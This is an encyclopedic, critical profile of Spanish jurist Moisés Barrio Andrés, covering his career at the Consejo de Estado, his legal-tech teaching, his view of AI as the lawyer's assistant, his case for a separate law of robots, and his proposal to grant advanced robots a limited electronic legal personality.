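# Moisés Barrio Andrés: career and writings on digital law, robots and AI

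## Education, public service and teaching

Moisés Barrio Andrés is a Spanish jurist who teaches and writes about digital law, a single field that covers the rules on the internet, data, platforms and new technologies. Since 2009 he has been a letrado, or career lawyer, of the Consejo de Estado, the Spanish government's supreme advisory body. People who follow AI law in Spanish usually come across him through his books on internet law and robots, his proposal to treat advanced robots as legal persons, or his commentaries on the EU AI Act, the 2024 regulation that sets duties for AI systems according to the risk they pose.

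Official records cover only a small part of Barrio Andrés's career. The state gazette published his 2009 appointment, and a university report confirms one of his courses. Almost everything else comes from biographical notes in book catalogues, conference programmes and professional websites. These notes are rarely dated, and he presumably wrote or supplied them himself, as authors usually do.

### The Consejo de Estado and its letrados

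Article 107 of the Spanish Constitution makes the Consejo de Estado the government's supreme consultative body. Its organic law (official gazette BOE, 1980) gives it autonomy in its organisation and work to keep its advice objective and independent, and requires it to watch over compliance with the Constitution and the rest of the legal order. Under the *Reglamento Orgánico del Consejo de Estado* (BOE, 1980), it must give an opinion, or *dictamen*, on any matter that the government or its members refer to it. In the preamble to its 2004 reform of the body (BOE, 2004), parliament credited these opinions with securing the legal quality of the executive's rules and decisions.

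This work is narrower than the word "advisory" may suggest. *La función constitucional del Consejo de Estado tras su reforma*, a study of that reform, describes the function as strictly technical and legal, and more precisely as a matter of administrative law. A typical question is whether a draft decree has a proper legal basis, which is far removed from whether robots should have rights.

A letrado studies the file and drafts the opinion. The councillors then debate the draft and vote on it, so the final opinion belongs to the institution rather than the letrado.

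Letrados enter by *oposición*, the competitive examination through which Spain recruits its senior civil servants. The call in BOE (2013) offered three places, open to adult Spanish nationals below retirement age with a law degree. The calls in BOE (2001) and BOE (2021) both set five exercises and describe the first in nearly the same words. Candidates draw twelve topics by lot from a published syllabus, one for each subject, starting with constitutional law and the general part of administrative law. They then speak on all twelve in at most an hour and a half. Barrio Andrés sat the competition between 2001 and 2021, so his very probably had the same form.

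The Consejo had called that competition on 9 October 2008. On 9 July 2009 its president, the constitutional scholar Francisco Rubio Llorente, accepted the examining board's proposal and appointed Barrio Andrés and Rocío Tarlea Jiménez. The gazette published the decision on 17 July as BOE's *Resolución de 9 de julio de 2009* (2009). The two had twenty working days to take up their posts, and the appointment took effect only when they did, so their service began a little later that summer.

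### Training, software and the bar

The only evidence for Barrio Andrés's degrees comes from his biographical notes. In the fullest of the older notes, in *Internet de las Cosas*, he lists a law degree from ICADE (the law and business school of Comillas university in Madrid), a research master's in legal sciences taught by ICADE, ESADE and Deusto, and a doctorate in law from Carlos III University of Madrid. A later note on the website of Abogacía Española, the national bar organisation, adds that the doctorate earned the top mark, *cum laude*. Neither note gives the thesis title or date. The older one mentions a 2018 prize and "more than fourteen years" of practice since 2004, which dates it to about 2018 or 2019, so he had the doctorate by then.

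Biographical notes also list "postgraduate studies" at Harvard and the London School of Economics. The phrase could mean anything from a summer course to a full programme, and no note lists a degree from either place. *Manual de Derecho Digital* mentions Harvard but not the London School of Economics.

Unlike most Spanish public lawyers, Barrio Andrés has a background in the software business. According to the note at Abogacía Española, he founded the company IDESOFT in 1992, at the age of eleven. He describes it as a pioneer in selling programs over the internet and says that it later developed technology and cybersecurity products for private and public clients. Spanish commercial law allows only adults to trade on their own account, so he can hardly have run the firm in the legal sense at that age. "Founded" probably means that he started it informally and that somebody formalized it later.

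According to the note in *Internet de las Cosas* and *Moisés Barrio*, a 2019 speaker profile from the digital business fair DES, he was chief executive until two years before each appeared, or about 2016 or 2017. By that account, he had worked in software for some twelve years when he joined the Madrid bar in 2004, and he still headed the company during his first seven or eight years as a letrado. He was also a practising lawyer and an arbitrator in this period.

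According to the DES profile, Barrio Andrés was also data protection officer of the Consejo de Estado in 2019, a post the book notes don't mention. EU law requires every public authority to appoint such an officer to oversee its handling of personal data. The post is the only one of his duties at the Consejo that any of the notes connects with technology.

### Teaching, editing and advising

Abogacía Española lists Barrio Andrés as a professor of digital law at Carlos III, ICADE, San Pablo CEU, the Complutense and the Madrid bar association, but gives no years for these posts. The Spanish word *profesor* covers every kind of university teacher, and he does not claim to hold a chair. In the older notes, he listed his subjects as internet and telecommunications law and the law of economic regulation.

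Barrio Andrés directs a postgraduate diploma in legal technology at the Complutense's school of legal practice, which is his best-documented post. The 2022 programme, Escuela de Práctica Jurídica's *Diploma de Alta Especialización en Legal Tech y Transformación Digital*, set out fifty hours of classes on Friday afternoons from 25 February to 3 June, for 1,200 euros, with thirty places in the room and others online. The course began with the technologies (blockchain, AI, smart contracts, chatbots), then covered their use in large firms, small firms, company legal departments, notaries' offices, land registries and courts, and ended with workshops. The teachers included a commercial judge from Barcelona, two registrars, the technology director of the law firm Uría Menéndez and the head of transformation in Banco Santander's legal department.

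In *Tecnología, habilidades y enseñanza del Derecho*, part of a Complutense teaching project, Rayón Ballesteros records that Barrio Andrés opened a day of talks for law students on 30 March 2022 and lists him as the course's director.

The course has a companion book, *Legal Tech* (2023), a collective volume that Barrio Andrés directed, in which practitioners explain how digital tools are changing the legal professions. The first edition appeared in June 2019. The second, from January 2023, added chapters on the metaverse, Latin America, litigation management and digital justice, among other subjects. A library record lists the second edition at 877 pages (Barrio Andrés, Benyekhlef and colleagues, 2023, *Legal tech*). At least two contributors, Concepción Campos Acuña and Jimena Campuzano Gómez-Acebo, also taught on the diploma.

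Legal publishers have been closely involved in Barrio Andrés's educational work. Wolters Kluwer published the first edition of the book and gave the diploma's students access to its tools, including one that uses AI to analyse case law. Its head of content was also one of the diploma's teachers. Barrio Andrés now sits on the advisory board of Aranzadi LA LEY, another publisher. Both companies sell legal technology, which readers may want to bear in mind when he recommends it.

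Barrio Andrés's other roles are honorary, editorial or advisory. The older book notes list him as a corresponding member of the Royal Academy of Jurisprudence and Legislation, a rank below its numbered members, while the newer one lists him only as a "member". He was secretary of *Documentación Administrativa*, a journal of public administration, and of a legal debating forum. He also belonged to the expert group on cyber policy at the Real Instituto Elcano, a Madrid think tank. In 2018 he won a research prize in digital law from Enatic, an association of technology lawyers. He describes himself as an "advisor to various states and the European Union", but he does not name a client, and no institution confirms this in these sources.

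In March 2026, an undated note at Abogacía Española described him as letrado, adviser on digital regulation, professor of digital law, director of the Complutense programme and member of the Aranzadi LA LEY board. This is the best available evidence of his current posts, though it may be out of date. The note omits his work at the bar, the arbitration, the journal and the data protection post, so it is safer to treat these as past. His article signatures also suggest this change. He signed *Hacia la transformación digital de las profesiones jurídicas* (2019) as letrado, professor, arbitrator and lawyer, but in *ChatGPT y su impacto en las profesiones jurídicas* (2023) "consultant" replaced the last two.

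### AI as the lawyer's assistant

Since 2019, Barrio Andrés has defended the same view of how AI will affect his own profession. He signs his articles as letrado, but the view is his own. The Consejo de Estado states its position in its opinions, and his articles neither bind it nor report that position.

Barrio Andrés opens his 2019 paper for the Elcano institute by disagreeing with Richard Susskind, a British writer on the future of legal services. Susskind had predicted in 2008 that advanced systems, cheaper workers supported by technology, or laypeople using online self-help tools would largely replace traditional lawyers in the long run. Barrio Andrés replies that the technology will take over lower-value tasks and so make lawyers more valuable.

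Barrio Andrés analyses legal work task by task. He thinks whether a machine can take over a task depends on how structured and repetitive it is and whether its complications are predictable. By this standard, a lease or the opening petition for a payment order is easier to automate than an appeal to the Supreme Court. He expects document management, billing and the checking of forms to be automated first, and contract drafting, due diligence and the search of evidence files to be automated in part. He expects advice to clients, court appearances, interviews with claimants and academic research to be hard to automate, because they require creativity or reading people's emotions. He therefore argues that lawyers should decide which tasks to automate, which to standardise and which to keep as craft. He also thinks they should learn basic programming and that law schools should change their curricula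 accordingly.

It isn't obvious how far this departs from Susskind. In the same paper, Barrio Andrés grants that machines will gradually take on even tasks that look hard to automate, "with the eventual replacement" of the professional. He says the technology helps lawyers "at least for the moment", and expects the legal professions in their traditional form to disappear in less than two decades. One of the new careers he foresees, the "legal technologist" who bridges law and computing, is Susskind's idea.

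The paper also doesn't show that cheaper legal work would bring in enough new demand to offset the hours saved. If software halves the hours a case needs, each remaining lawyer may well be worth more while the market needs fewer of them. The paper has no figures on pay or employment, and the numbers it does have measure readiness for change. They come from a Wolters Kluwer survey of more than seven hundred professionals in Europe and the United States, of whom 34% thought their organisation very well prepared for change and 22% had begun a digital transformation.

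His own edited book contains some contrary evidence. Victoria Ortega, who then headed the national bar council, writes favorably about technology in her chapter. She reports that the share of Spanish lawyers who felt unprepared to use it fell from 45% in 2019 to 15% in 2021, and she argues that good tools let a lawyer working alone take on a bank. But she also describes fierce competition from companies that sell legal services at "ridiculous prices" without making clear that no registered lawyer deals with the client in person. Technology has lowered the value of the work of lawyers who lose business to these companies.

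By May 2023 Barrio Andrés had turned to large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. He noted that GPT-4 had scored around the 90th percentile in the American bar examination, and he listed what such models could already help with: legal research, drafting claims and contracts, summarising, reviewing documents, tracking deadlines and answering clients' routine questions. Compared with the 2019 list, this one gives machines some of the work of helping with legal argument and dealing with clients. He still concluded that the model is an assistant, but he warned more sharply that lawyers who refuse the tools will lose their places to lawyers who use them.

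His explanation of the technology is weaker than his practical advice. He describes the models as joining and returning fragments of scanned text, but a language model generates text from statistical patterns learned in training. He also writes that ChatGPT learned without any human supervision, although OpenAI had used human ratings to shape its answers. Several of the limits he lists, such as knowledge frozen in September 2021 and a frequent inability to cite sources, were true of that spring's products but apply much less now. His warning that lawyers should expect gross errors from these systems, for which he had coined the term "algorithmic absurdities", remains more relevant.

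The later interview repeats the thesis in its headline, "La IA no es tu competencia, es tu asistente" (AI is not your competitor, it is your assistant). It probably dates from 2025 and appears in *Mapa Web*, the interview index of the Spanish legal news site El Derecho. By then this view of AI had become common among the Spanish lawyers the site interviews. One calls AI an accelerator, not a substitute, and another holds that responsibility and decisions remain with the lawyer. Rodrigo Caballero Veganzones is more worried and seems to see AI as competition. He says the challenge of 2026 is to defend what a professional offers against work done with AI.

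In 2026, the problem in the courts has been lawyers who trusted the assistant too much. Europa Press' *El TSXG multa a un abogado con 1.800 euros* (2026) reports that in July the high court of Galicia fined a lawyer 1,800 euros over an appeal containing AI "inventions" that nobody had checked. The judges called it a breach of the most elementary professional duties. A single fine cannot show how common the problem is, but this one fits what Barrio Andrés wrote about errors in 2023 and shows that the lawyer is held responsible for them.

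The Spanish judges Montalbán Losada, Piñeiro Vilas and Serrano (2026) discuss the use of AI in the courts in *Boletín Inteligencia Artificial*, a bulletin of the association Juezas y Jueces para la Democracia. Montalbán Losada uses Instruction 2/2026 of the judiciary's governing council to separate legitimate support from uses incompatible with judging. He worries that help can turn into delegation without the judge noticing, a risk that the picture of AI as an assistant tends to hide. Piñeiro Vilas calls this risk "cognitive delegation" and wants judicial independence to include a judge's real capacity to form their own view.

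The point also applies to jurists who aren't judges. In 2019 Barrio Andrés assigned the gathering and sifting of information to machines and the framing of questions and arguments to jurists. But sifting a file determines which facts the jurist sees first and which never come up, so a good part of the framing happens during the sifting.

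## From internet law to a separate law of robots

Barrio Andrés wrote about copyright on the internet before he turned to robots. Around the start of 2012, in *El procedimiento para el cierre de páginas web en el derecho español*, he examined the "Ley Sinde", the popular name for the Spanish rules that let a government commission order websites to take down pirated works. He explained that criminal law had failed against such sites because courts usually required a commercial motive and substantial economic damage to convict. The new procedure was meant to be quick, giving a site's operator 48 hours to answer a complaint and, if the commission found an infringement, 24 hours to remove the material. If the operator refused, a judge had to authorise any blocking, because closing a site can restrict freedom of expression.

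Barrio Andrés approved of the aim but predicted that the procedure would have little or no effect. An operator could move the site to a server outside Spain. Users could also collect links in a shared Google spreadsheet, and then the authorities would have to close Google. He thought that only an international treaty could protect copyright online, and that Spain acting alone could do little more than educate users and encourage legal services. He based these judgments on how the network works, since the procedure was too new to have produced results. The article already sets out his later position that whatever is illegal offline is illegal online too, and that legislators who ignore the technology write rules that don't work.

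### The internet-law books

Barrio Andrés published at least four books in 2017, including one on cybercrime and one on copyright. The reviewer of the copyright book wrote, in *Moisés Barrio Andrés: Derecho Público y Propiedad Intelectual*, that the internet had made universal access to culture possible but had also become the main threat to authors' rights. *Fundamentos del Derecho de Internet*, the general treatise of the group, covers the coordination of the network, its legal sources, infrastructure, services, data protection and copyright. The second edition adds blockchain, regulation by algorithm and digital rights.

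In *Derecho público e Internet* (2017), Barrio Andrés places the internet within public law, and administrative law in particular, because online communication depends on a physical layer of copper, fibre, submarine cables and satellites, which states everywhere regulate as telecommunications. He argues that the end of the state telephone monopolies strengthened public law in this area. A "universal service", a minimum that everyone must be able to obtain, replaced the old "public service" and now includes a working internet connection. In the epilogue he proposes writing a fundamental right of internet access into the Constitution. Some regional statutes already mention access, but only as a guiding principle, which he considers too weak.

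The administrative lawyer Martín Bassols Coma reviewed the book favorably in *Moisés Barrio Andrés: Derecho Público e Internet* (2018). He praised its clarity and said that Barrio Andrés's teenage programming and software company had given him insights that jurists usually miss. His information about the company came from an article by Barrio Andrés, so the review doesn't independently confirm it. Bassols Coma was more critical of the law itself, which he called largely deficient and overloaded with technical references, though he granted that it had helped the internet to spread.

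In *Ciberderecho* (2018), Barrio Andrés argued that internet law had become a separate discipline. Pablo García Mexía, a lawyer of the Spanish parliament, gives Barrio Andrés's reasons in *Moisés Barrio Andrés: Ciberderecho* (2019): the digital environment had produced new concepts and needs, the field had outgrown its early practical phase, and public authorities were now clearly present online. Barrio Andrés conceded that the discipline was fragmented and incomplete. He described four ways of regulating cyberspace: through states, treaties, international bodies such as ICANN (which manages domain names), and software code, which determines what users can do regardless of the law.

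García Mexía points out that all four were classics of the field, and that the new claim was that they complement one another. In the 2012 article, Barrio Andrés had described the internet as a supranational space that took precedence over territorial sovereignty, and a treaty as indispensable. By 2018 he held that cyberspace had no special legal status and that treaties were one tool of four. García Mexía called the book a key work in the history of cyberlaw, but he was a sympathetic reader, since he had long shared Barrio Andrés's view of the discipline's autonomy. García Mexía still thought that the internet's global reach was probably its main unsolved legal problem.

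Barrio Andrés also published a book on connected objects, *Internet de las Cosas*, in 2018. In *Reseña del libro Internet de las cosas* (2019), Laura Caballero Trenado describes the book's subject as a mixed set of enabling technologies rather than a single invention. Connected objects bring internet law closer to robots, because an online fault or attack can now have physical effects in people's homes.

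### The case for a new branch

Wolters Kluwer published *Derecho de los Robots* in March 2018. Barrio Andrés directed the volume, and the American law professor A. Michael Froomkin wrote the prologue. Ten authors, including a doctor, an engineer and several public officials, each wrote a chapter. Barrio Andrés's own chapter moves from internet law to robot law, with only about four pages on whether a law of robots is viable.

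In *Robotics and the law* (Consorseguros, 2018), Antonio González Estévez of Spain's public insurance consortium reports two grounds from that chapter for a separate branch of law: the various uses of robots belong to a single field of research and innovation, and that field has enough economic and social weight to need regulation. The new branch would have to decide who holds the rights and responsibilities that arise when non-humans act, and deal with the social effects of replacing people with machines. In *Reseña* (2019), Caballero Trenado called the book the first of its kind in Spanish and indispensable for reference. Both reviewers mainly summarise and praise the chapters, and neither asks whether robots need their own branch of law.

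Barrio Andrés made the case more fully that September in *Robótica, inteligencia artificial y Derecho* (2018), a paper for the Elcano institute. He starts from what robots have in common: they work with some autonomy, they are unpredictable, and, unlike ordinary software, they act on the physical world and can cause physical harm. The most advanced systems also adapt to circumstances instead of repeating instructions. His example is AlphaGo, the Google program that beat leading Go players with moves no human had thought of. AlphaGo has no body, however, so it illustrates unpredictability but not the physical danger that is supposed to distinguish robots from software.

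From these features Barrio Andrés infers that existing law leaves gaps, above all over who pays for harm. A robot may have changed its own code, found a solution that no person foresaw, or come under attack from hackers. Even an ordinary bug can arise from the combined changes of several teams. He lists three new risks:

- The autonomy risk comes from "decisions" that an AI agent takes by itself.
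- The association risk comes from close cooperation between people and advanced systems.
- The network risk arises when a system works in close integration with others in the cloud.

The paper gives no examples of these risks, but his later articles contain some that fit. A program that buys something illegal its owner never wanted is an example of the autonomy risk. A guard who has to supervise too many surveillance robots to do so properly is an example of the association risk. Driverless cars that exchange traffic data all day and download updates without their owners' knowledge are an example of the network risk. The last two risks are difficult for a lawyer used to asking which person or product caused the damage, because the answer may be several of each.

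Labour law and environmental law became separate branches when new problems outgrew the old rules, and Barrio Andrés expects the same to happen with the law of robots. As he had said of internet law, the new branch would adapt existing general law and create new law where necessary. He says this was happening in the United States with domestic drones and driverless cars. He also wanted legislators to act early, while they could still influence how the machines were designed, and he treated the European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robotics as a programme of work.

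Barrio Andrés's argument is weakest where he infers from gaps in existing law that robots need a separate branch of law. The gaps he describes are mostly in liability law, and a legislature can fill those by amending liability law. He asks whether making the existing rules more general would be enough, but never explains why it wouldn't be. The American judge Frank Easterbrook made a similar objection to internet law in 1996. He compared it to a "law of the horse", a collection of cases about sales, injuries and licences connected only by the animal, and thought students would learn more from the general rules.

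The historical parallel is also inconclusive. Labour law developed around the relationship between employers and workers with less bargaining power, and it acquired its own statutes and, in Spain, its own courts. Environmental law has its own permits and inspectors. By contrast, robot law in 2018 had a non-binding parliamentary resolution. The precedents show that a new branch of law can form, but they suggest that it forms after the legislation rather than before it.

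The contents of *Derecho de los Robots* partly support Easterbrook's side. Most of the legal chapters follow existing branches of law: civil liability, criminal law, labour law and tax. As Caballero Trenado reports, Juan Gómez-Riesco concludes that for now the existing systems of tort law must cover the damage robots cause. Elena Domínguez wants civil and administrative rules first and as little change to the Criminal Code as possible. Roberto García Portero asks for a specific legal framework for robots in health care, which is closer to the view of the volume's director.

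An implausible figure weakens the economic argument. Barrio Andrés wrote that the robotics market would reach "45 billones de dólares" by 2020. In Spanish that means 45 trillion dollars, about twice the annual output of the United States, so he probably mistranslated the English "billion". He repeated the figure in 2024 but changed the date to 2023.

A single crash of a connected machine can raise questions of product safety, data protection, insurance and criminal law, and someone has to be able to consider them together. This is a good reason for courses, handbooks and specialists. But Barrio Andrés also claims "academic and legal autonomy" for the field, and to support legal autonomy he would need rules or principles that work differently for robots than for everything else.

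### What counts as a robot

A separate law of robots must define which machines it covers. *De Nuevo Sobre la Persona Robótica* (2024) uses a test from the researchers Pfeifer and Scheier, which Barrio Andrés had already used in the 2018 book. Under this test, an intelligent robot must sense, think and act. It needs sensors to detect changes around it, processors and AI to decide how to respond, and actuators, such as motors, to carry out the response in the physical world.

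He gives three examples. A laptop with a camera can capture its surroundings and process the image to some extent, but it is not a robot because it does nothing physical. A remote-controlled car with a camera detects its surroundings and moves through them, but it does not meet the thinking requirement because a person drives it. A driverless car is a robot because it senses, thinks and acts.

Barrio Andrés doesn't apply this test strictly. He says that a machine that only delivers information in digital form does not act and is therefore not a robot. Yet at the start of the same article he uses "robot" to cover AI systems in general, and his list of robots includes wearable technology. A bracelet that measures a pulse and displays a number would seem to fail the test just as the laptop does.

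*Cuestiones actuales del Derecho de los robots* (2024) defines a robot much more broadly, as any device that can affect the outside world in response to a trigger it detects. The definition requires neither intelligence nor a body, so it covers programmable room thermostats, algorithms that buy and sell shares when the market moves, and missile defence systems.

Barrio Andrés then sets the simple robots aside because they raise no unusual legal problems. General product safety law covers the thermostat, while workplace safety and civil liability rules cover the assembly-line robot. The new questions come from advanced robots, especially those that behave autonomously.

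It is hard to see how one branch of law could rest on both definitions. The wide one includes the thermostat, for which Barrio Andrés says ordinary law is enough. Labour law also covers easy cases, but it applies its special rules to them, whereas most of what the wide definition covers needs no robot law. The narrow definition leaves out the trading algorithm, which can act autonomously and do serious damage. In all his hard cases, no person decides each step. A branch based on that feature would be more coherent than one based on either definition, though "robots" would be an odd name for what it covers.

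The 2018 book had already left this open. Its first chapter, by Juan García-Prieto Cuesta, lists the "softbot", which is made only of software, as one kind of robot.

### Calo's three properties and Balkin's objection

To explain why robots pose problems for the law, Barrio Andrés relies on Ryan Calo, an American scholar of robot law, who attributes three distinctive properties to them. One is embodiment, meaning that a robot combines the free flow of data on the internet with the power to injure people. Barrio Andrés therefore thinks the maker of a robotic platform that causes physical injury could not rely on the generous exemptions from liability that internet platforms enjoy for what their users do.

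Barrio Andrés says that unpredictability, which Calo calls emergent behaviour, is the property of robots that all scholars accept. A system that learns can find solutions and make mistakes that no person would. Criminal law relies on intent and civil law on reasonable care, and both concepts are hard to apply when engineers have designed a machine to be unpredictable.

The third property is social impact. In a series of experiments, the psychologist Peter Kahn found that people did not think human-like robots were alive, but attributed mental states to them and did not treat them as objects. Kahn suggested that robots may belong to a new category of being. The constitutional scholar Jack Balkin is more cautious. He thinks people let a robot stand in for a person or an animal in certain contexts and for certain purposes, which he calls the substitution effect, but rarely mistake it for a living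 thing.

Balkin also disputes that a body is essential. Learning software can turn off the heating, unlock a door, call the police, trade shares, defraud, defame, threaten or seduce. The damage may be physical, economic, social or emotional, and a lawyer who concentrates on machines with bodies will overlook much of it. Barrio Andrés accepts the objection and adds the example of avatars in virtual worlds. For now, he wants both robots and AI systems to carry black boxes, like those in aircraft, that record their activity and the orders they receive.

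In answer to Balkin, Barrio Andrés admits that nobody yet knows whether robots and AI will converge or diverge, but he expects them to merge into one category, so that the distinction will no longer be useful. He compares this to telephone calls, which once had their own network but now run through the internet router as one more online service.

Current AI agents pass the wide test but not the narrow one, because they take in their surroundings, choose a response and act on it without having a body. They browse the web, write messages, run software and buy things on a user's behalf. Barrio Andrés discusses an early example, a real 2014 case in which a bot that placed random orders on the dark web bought ecstasy pills for its owner, who had neither intended nor foreseen the purchase. Barrio Andrés writes that it might be enough to say the owner should have foreseen it, but that this becomes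 harder to maintain when the possibility of a crime was remote. The difficulty would be the same if the bot had a body. An agent connected to a smart lock can also open a front door, with the lock serving as its actuator.

Barrio Andrés seems to have been right to treat robots and AI together on questions of autonomy and responsibility, but their physical differences still matter to the law. A delivery robot can run over a stranger who has never agreed to anything, so it raises questions of road safety and compulsory insurance that a shopping agent doesn't. The telephone is an imperfect precedent for merging the two fields. Calls now travel over the internet, but EU law still places special duties on services that use telephone numbers, such as providing free access to the emergency number 112.

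In Barrio Andrés's own comparison, the telephone became part of the internet. By the same logic, robots would become part of AI law. The EU legislature took that route in 2024 with an act that covers "AI systems" whether or not they have a physical body.

### General principles

In the second edition of *Derecho de los Robots* (2019), Barrio Andrés tried to give the new branch of law its own foundations. Robot law has no code from which a judge could extract its basic rules, so he proposed general principles to guide public policy, connect the scattered rules and fill the gaps between them. He followed the Spanish jurist José Luis Piñar Mañas, who argues that the newer and more specific a subject is, the more lawyers should go back to principles, because detailed rules can be obsolete before anyone has fully applied them.

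The first principle on the list is *indemnidad*, or freedom from harm, which requires the law to protect human beings against any harm caused by a robot. Barrio Andrés wants this to be a binding rule that courts can enforce and that applies from the design of the machine to its use. He remarks that a purely ethical rule threatens the offender only with sin and possibly eternal damnation. He recognises the idea of *indemnidad* in Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics and in a South Korean draft ethics charter of 2007.

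He finds the legal basis in human dignity, which Article 1 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights declares inviolable. The European Court of Human Rights has called dignity the essence of its convention, although the word does not appear in the text. He also borrows a rule from the Oviedo Convention on biomedicine that the interests of the human being prevail over the sole interest of society or science. Applied to robotics, this rule would stop manufacturers from putting the market before the individual.

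Taken literally, protection against *any* harm is too strict. Surgical robots cut people, cars sometimes hurt people, and a military robot may be designed to do harm. If the principle means only that robots must be reasonably safe, product safety law already requires that. People's dignity is also protected against employers, doctors and the police, so that protection is not specific to robots. The requirement that protection begin with the design is more distinctive, although data protection law already works that way. In 2024 Barrio Andrés still recommended these principles, along with any necessary legislative reforms.

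## The case for treating advanced robots as legal persons

Barrio Andrés wants the law to recognise the most advanced robots as electronic persons, with some rights and duties of their own. This is his most distinctive position, and he first defended it in a 2018 article, "Hacia una personalidad electrónica para los robots" (Towards an electronic personality for robots). In *De Nuevo Sobre la Persona Robótica* (2024), he defended it again and called himself one of the few authors who support it. The idea had entered European politics through a European Parliament resolution of 16 February 2017.

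### What the European Parliament asked for

In its *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose legislation on robots and AI and to "explore, analyse and consider" all possible legal solutions to the problem of liability. Parliament listed six. The first five deal with compulsory insurance, compensation funds, limited liability for those who pay into a fund, and a registration number linking each robot to its fund. The sixth, a long-term option, is to make at least the most advanced autonomous robots electronic persons "responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Parliament also said that, for the time being, responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot.

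An earlier version gave electronic persons "specific rights and obligations", as quoted in ITPro's *Should working robots be considered "electronic persons"?*, whereas the adopted paragraph mentions only the duty to repair damage. Mady Delvaux, the member who led the work, said she wanted to start a discussion about liability and wasn't presenting electronic personality as the best solution, according to Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood*.

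Barrio Andrés's summary overstates the resolution. In both his September 2018 paper for the Elcano institute and the 2024 article, he lists "creating a statute of electronic person" among the main lines of work that the Parliament set for legislators. He leaves out that this was one long-term option for study. Some of his critics also overstate the resolution. Lambea Rueda (2019), in *Robótica, cine y Derecho*, writes that the Parliament chose personality and forgot about insurance, funds and registers, although the resolution lists them too.

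The EU institutions then moved away from the idea. By the spring of 2018, Núñez Zorrilla (2018) was describing a change in the EU's position, towards treating AI systems as things. The following year, an independent expert group set up by the Commission published *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019). According to SCL's *Liability for AI*, the group found it unnecessary to give autonomous systems legal personality, because existing people and organisations can and should answer for the harm these systems cause.

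The European Parliament reversed its position on 20 October 2020. Its *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) states that it is not necessary to give AI systems legal personality, because harm nearly always results from somebody building, deploying or interfering with a system, and the law can hold those people liable even when nobody can trace the exact cause. Parliament adopted the text by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. It also rejected personality for AI in a resolution on intellectual property the same day, according to Lexgo's *European Parliament proposal for a future oriented civil liability framework*. The Commission never proposed an electronic person, and the EU AI Act doesn't create one.

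In the 2024 article, Barrio Andrés still cites the 2017 resolution as a pioneering precedent and doesn't mention the 2020 one. The omission matters because the Parliament is the most important institution he cites in support of the electronic person.

### How the argument works

Barrio Andrés begins with the history of the word "person". In ancient Rome only free citizens who were heads of their own households had full legal personality, and the law treated slaves as things. The Prussian code of 1794 still authorised the slave trade. The nineteenth-century civil codes then recognised two kinds of person: human beings, and organisations such as companies and associations.

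Jurists disagreed about the second kind. Friedrich Carl von Savigny held that only human beings are real persons and that the legislature invents the others. Otto von Gierke thought that a corporation really exists as a body, with a will distinct from those of its members. Hans Kelsen later went further than Savigny, arguing that even the individual "person" in law is only a set of rights and duties that legal rules attribute to somebody. Barrio Andrés's conclusion is close to Savigny's, though he doesn't formally take a side. He writes that a human being has personality simply by being human, while for organisations it is a technical device that the law uses to make certain lasting purposes possible.

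If legal personality is a device, the legislature can extend it to new kinds of entities. Spanish Law 19/2022 made the Mar Menor, a saltwater lagoon in Murcia, and its basin a legal person with rights. Barrio Andrés also cites a river in New Zealand, a Hindu idol, and the constitutions of Ecuador and Bolivia, which he says assign rights to Mother Earth. Like limited companies, these entities have no mind in the ordinary legal sense.

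He then argues that robots will need legal personality. He expects advanced robots to negotiate, deal with public authorities, appear in court and perhaps commit crimes. His example is a driverless car that works through a ride-hailing app such as Uber or Cabify. It would find and carry paying customers, and it would sometimes injure somebody. He thinks a robot must have personality before it can be liable, so a limited legal status would let the victim claim against the robot. The same status would let the robot enter into contracts, and could help to levy an "automation tax" and decide who owns what a robot creates.

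The conclusion follows only if the robot itself must be liable. When a dog bites a neighbour, Spanish law holds the dog's keeper liable, so the dog does not need to be a person. Lambea Rueda makes this criticism of the 2018 article. In her view, its supporters reason backwards by making the robot a person in order to hold it responsible, because they find it hard to allocate responsibility among the people who make and operate it.

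Commerce and taxation don't clearly require legal personality for robots either. A firm that lets software place its orders is ordinarily bound by them, and a state can tax a robot's owner. A robot would have its own income to tax only if the law first let it keep what it earned.

### A limited status, with a register and insurance

Barrio Andrés proposes a legal status for robots halfway between person and thing, which he calls a medium-term solution. He does not want robots to have the same rights as humans. At a minimum, a robot would have duties. It could also hold rights, mainly over property, and take part in court proceedings. Both software with some autonomy and machines with bodies could have this status, and he thinks it could also cover harm that a person and a machine cause together.

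He adds three safeguards. A public register would list the robots, each robot would receive a unique identifier when it went on the market, and insurance would cover damage to third parties. He leaves open how to finance the insurance, but says this choice would determine who bears all or part of the cost of the harm, which is the question the electronic person was supposed to help answer.

These safeguards have wider support than the status itself. Lambea Rueda accepts insurance, a register and black boxes, but she rejects a legal person with property rights but no personal rights. She thinks this division avoids the basic question of whether a robot is a subject or an object. Barrio Andrés could fairly answer that companies have owned property for two centuries without having a right to life.

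Barrio Andrés's own account of the history of companies suggests that a legal status confined to property might not stay that way. He recounts that companies began with modest powers, that their rights kept growing, and that many countries now prosecute them for crimes. Spanish courts even let companies invoke the constitutional right to honour. He tells this history to show that jurists get used to new kinds of person.

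### The open letter

In 2018 Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, wrote an open letter asking the Commission not to create electronic persons. More than 150 people from robotics, AI, law, medicine and ethics had signed it by April, according to *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* (Cuddy, 2018). *Legal Status of Robots* (RENFORCE Blog, 2018) gives the number as 257 by 8 June and includes one signatory's explanation for signing.

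The signatories thought that the proposal rested on a false belief that nobody could prove who was liable for an autonomous machine. They blamed this belief on science fiction, sensational announcements and an exaggerated idea of what robots could do. The letter, which UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?* reproduces, then rejects three possible models for the new status:

- If the model were the human being, robots would acquire rights to dignity, pay and citizenship, in conflict with human rights.
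- If it were the company, there would have to be human beings behind the robot to represent and direct it, and the signatories said that there are none.
- If it were the trust, an arrangement in which one person manages property for another, a human trustee would still be needed, and the question of liability would remain.

The argument about human rights doesn't apply to Barrio Andrés's proposal, because he rules out equality with humans. His general reply to the majority is that the company was also rejected before every legal system accepted it. That is true, but many rejected ideas never became institutions, and the reply doesn't answer the argument about companies. Shareholders provide a company's capital, directors take its decisions, and members pursue a purpose through it. Barrio Andrés's own account of legal persons refers to the purposes of "social organisations", and a delivery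 robot is not a social organisation.

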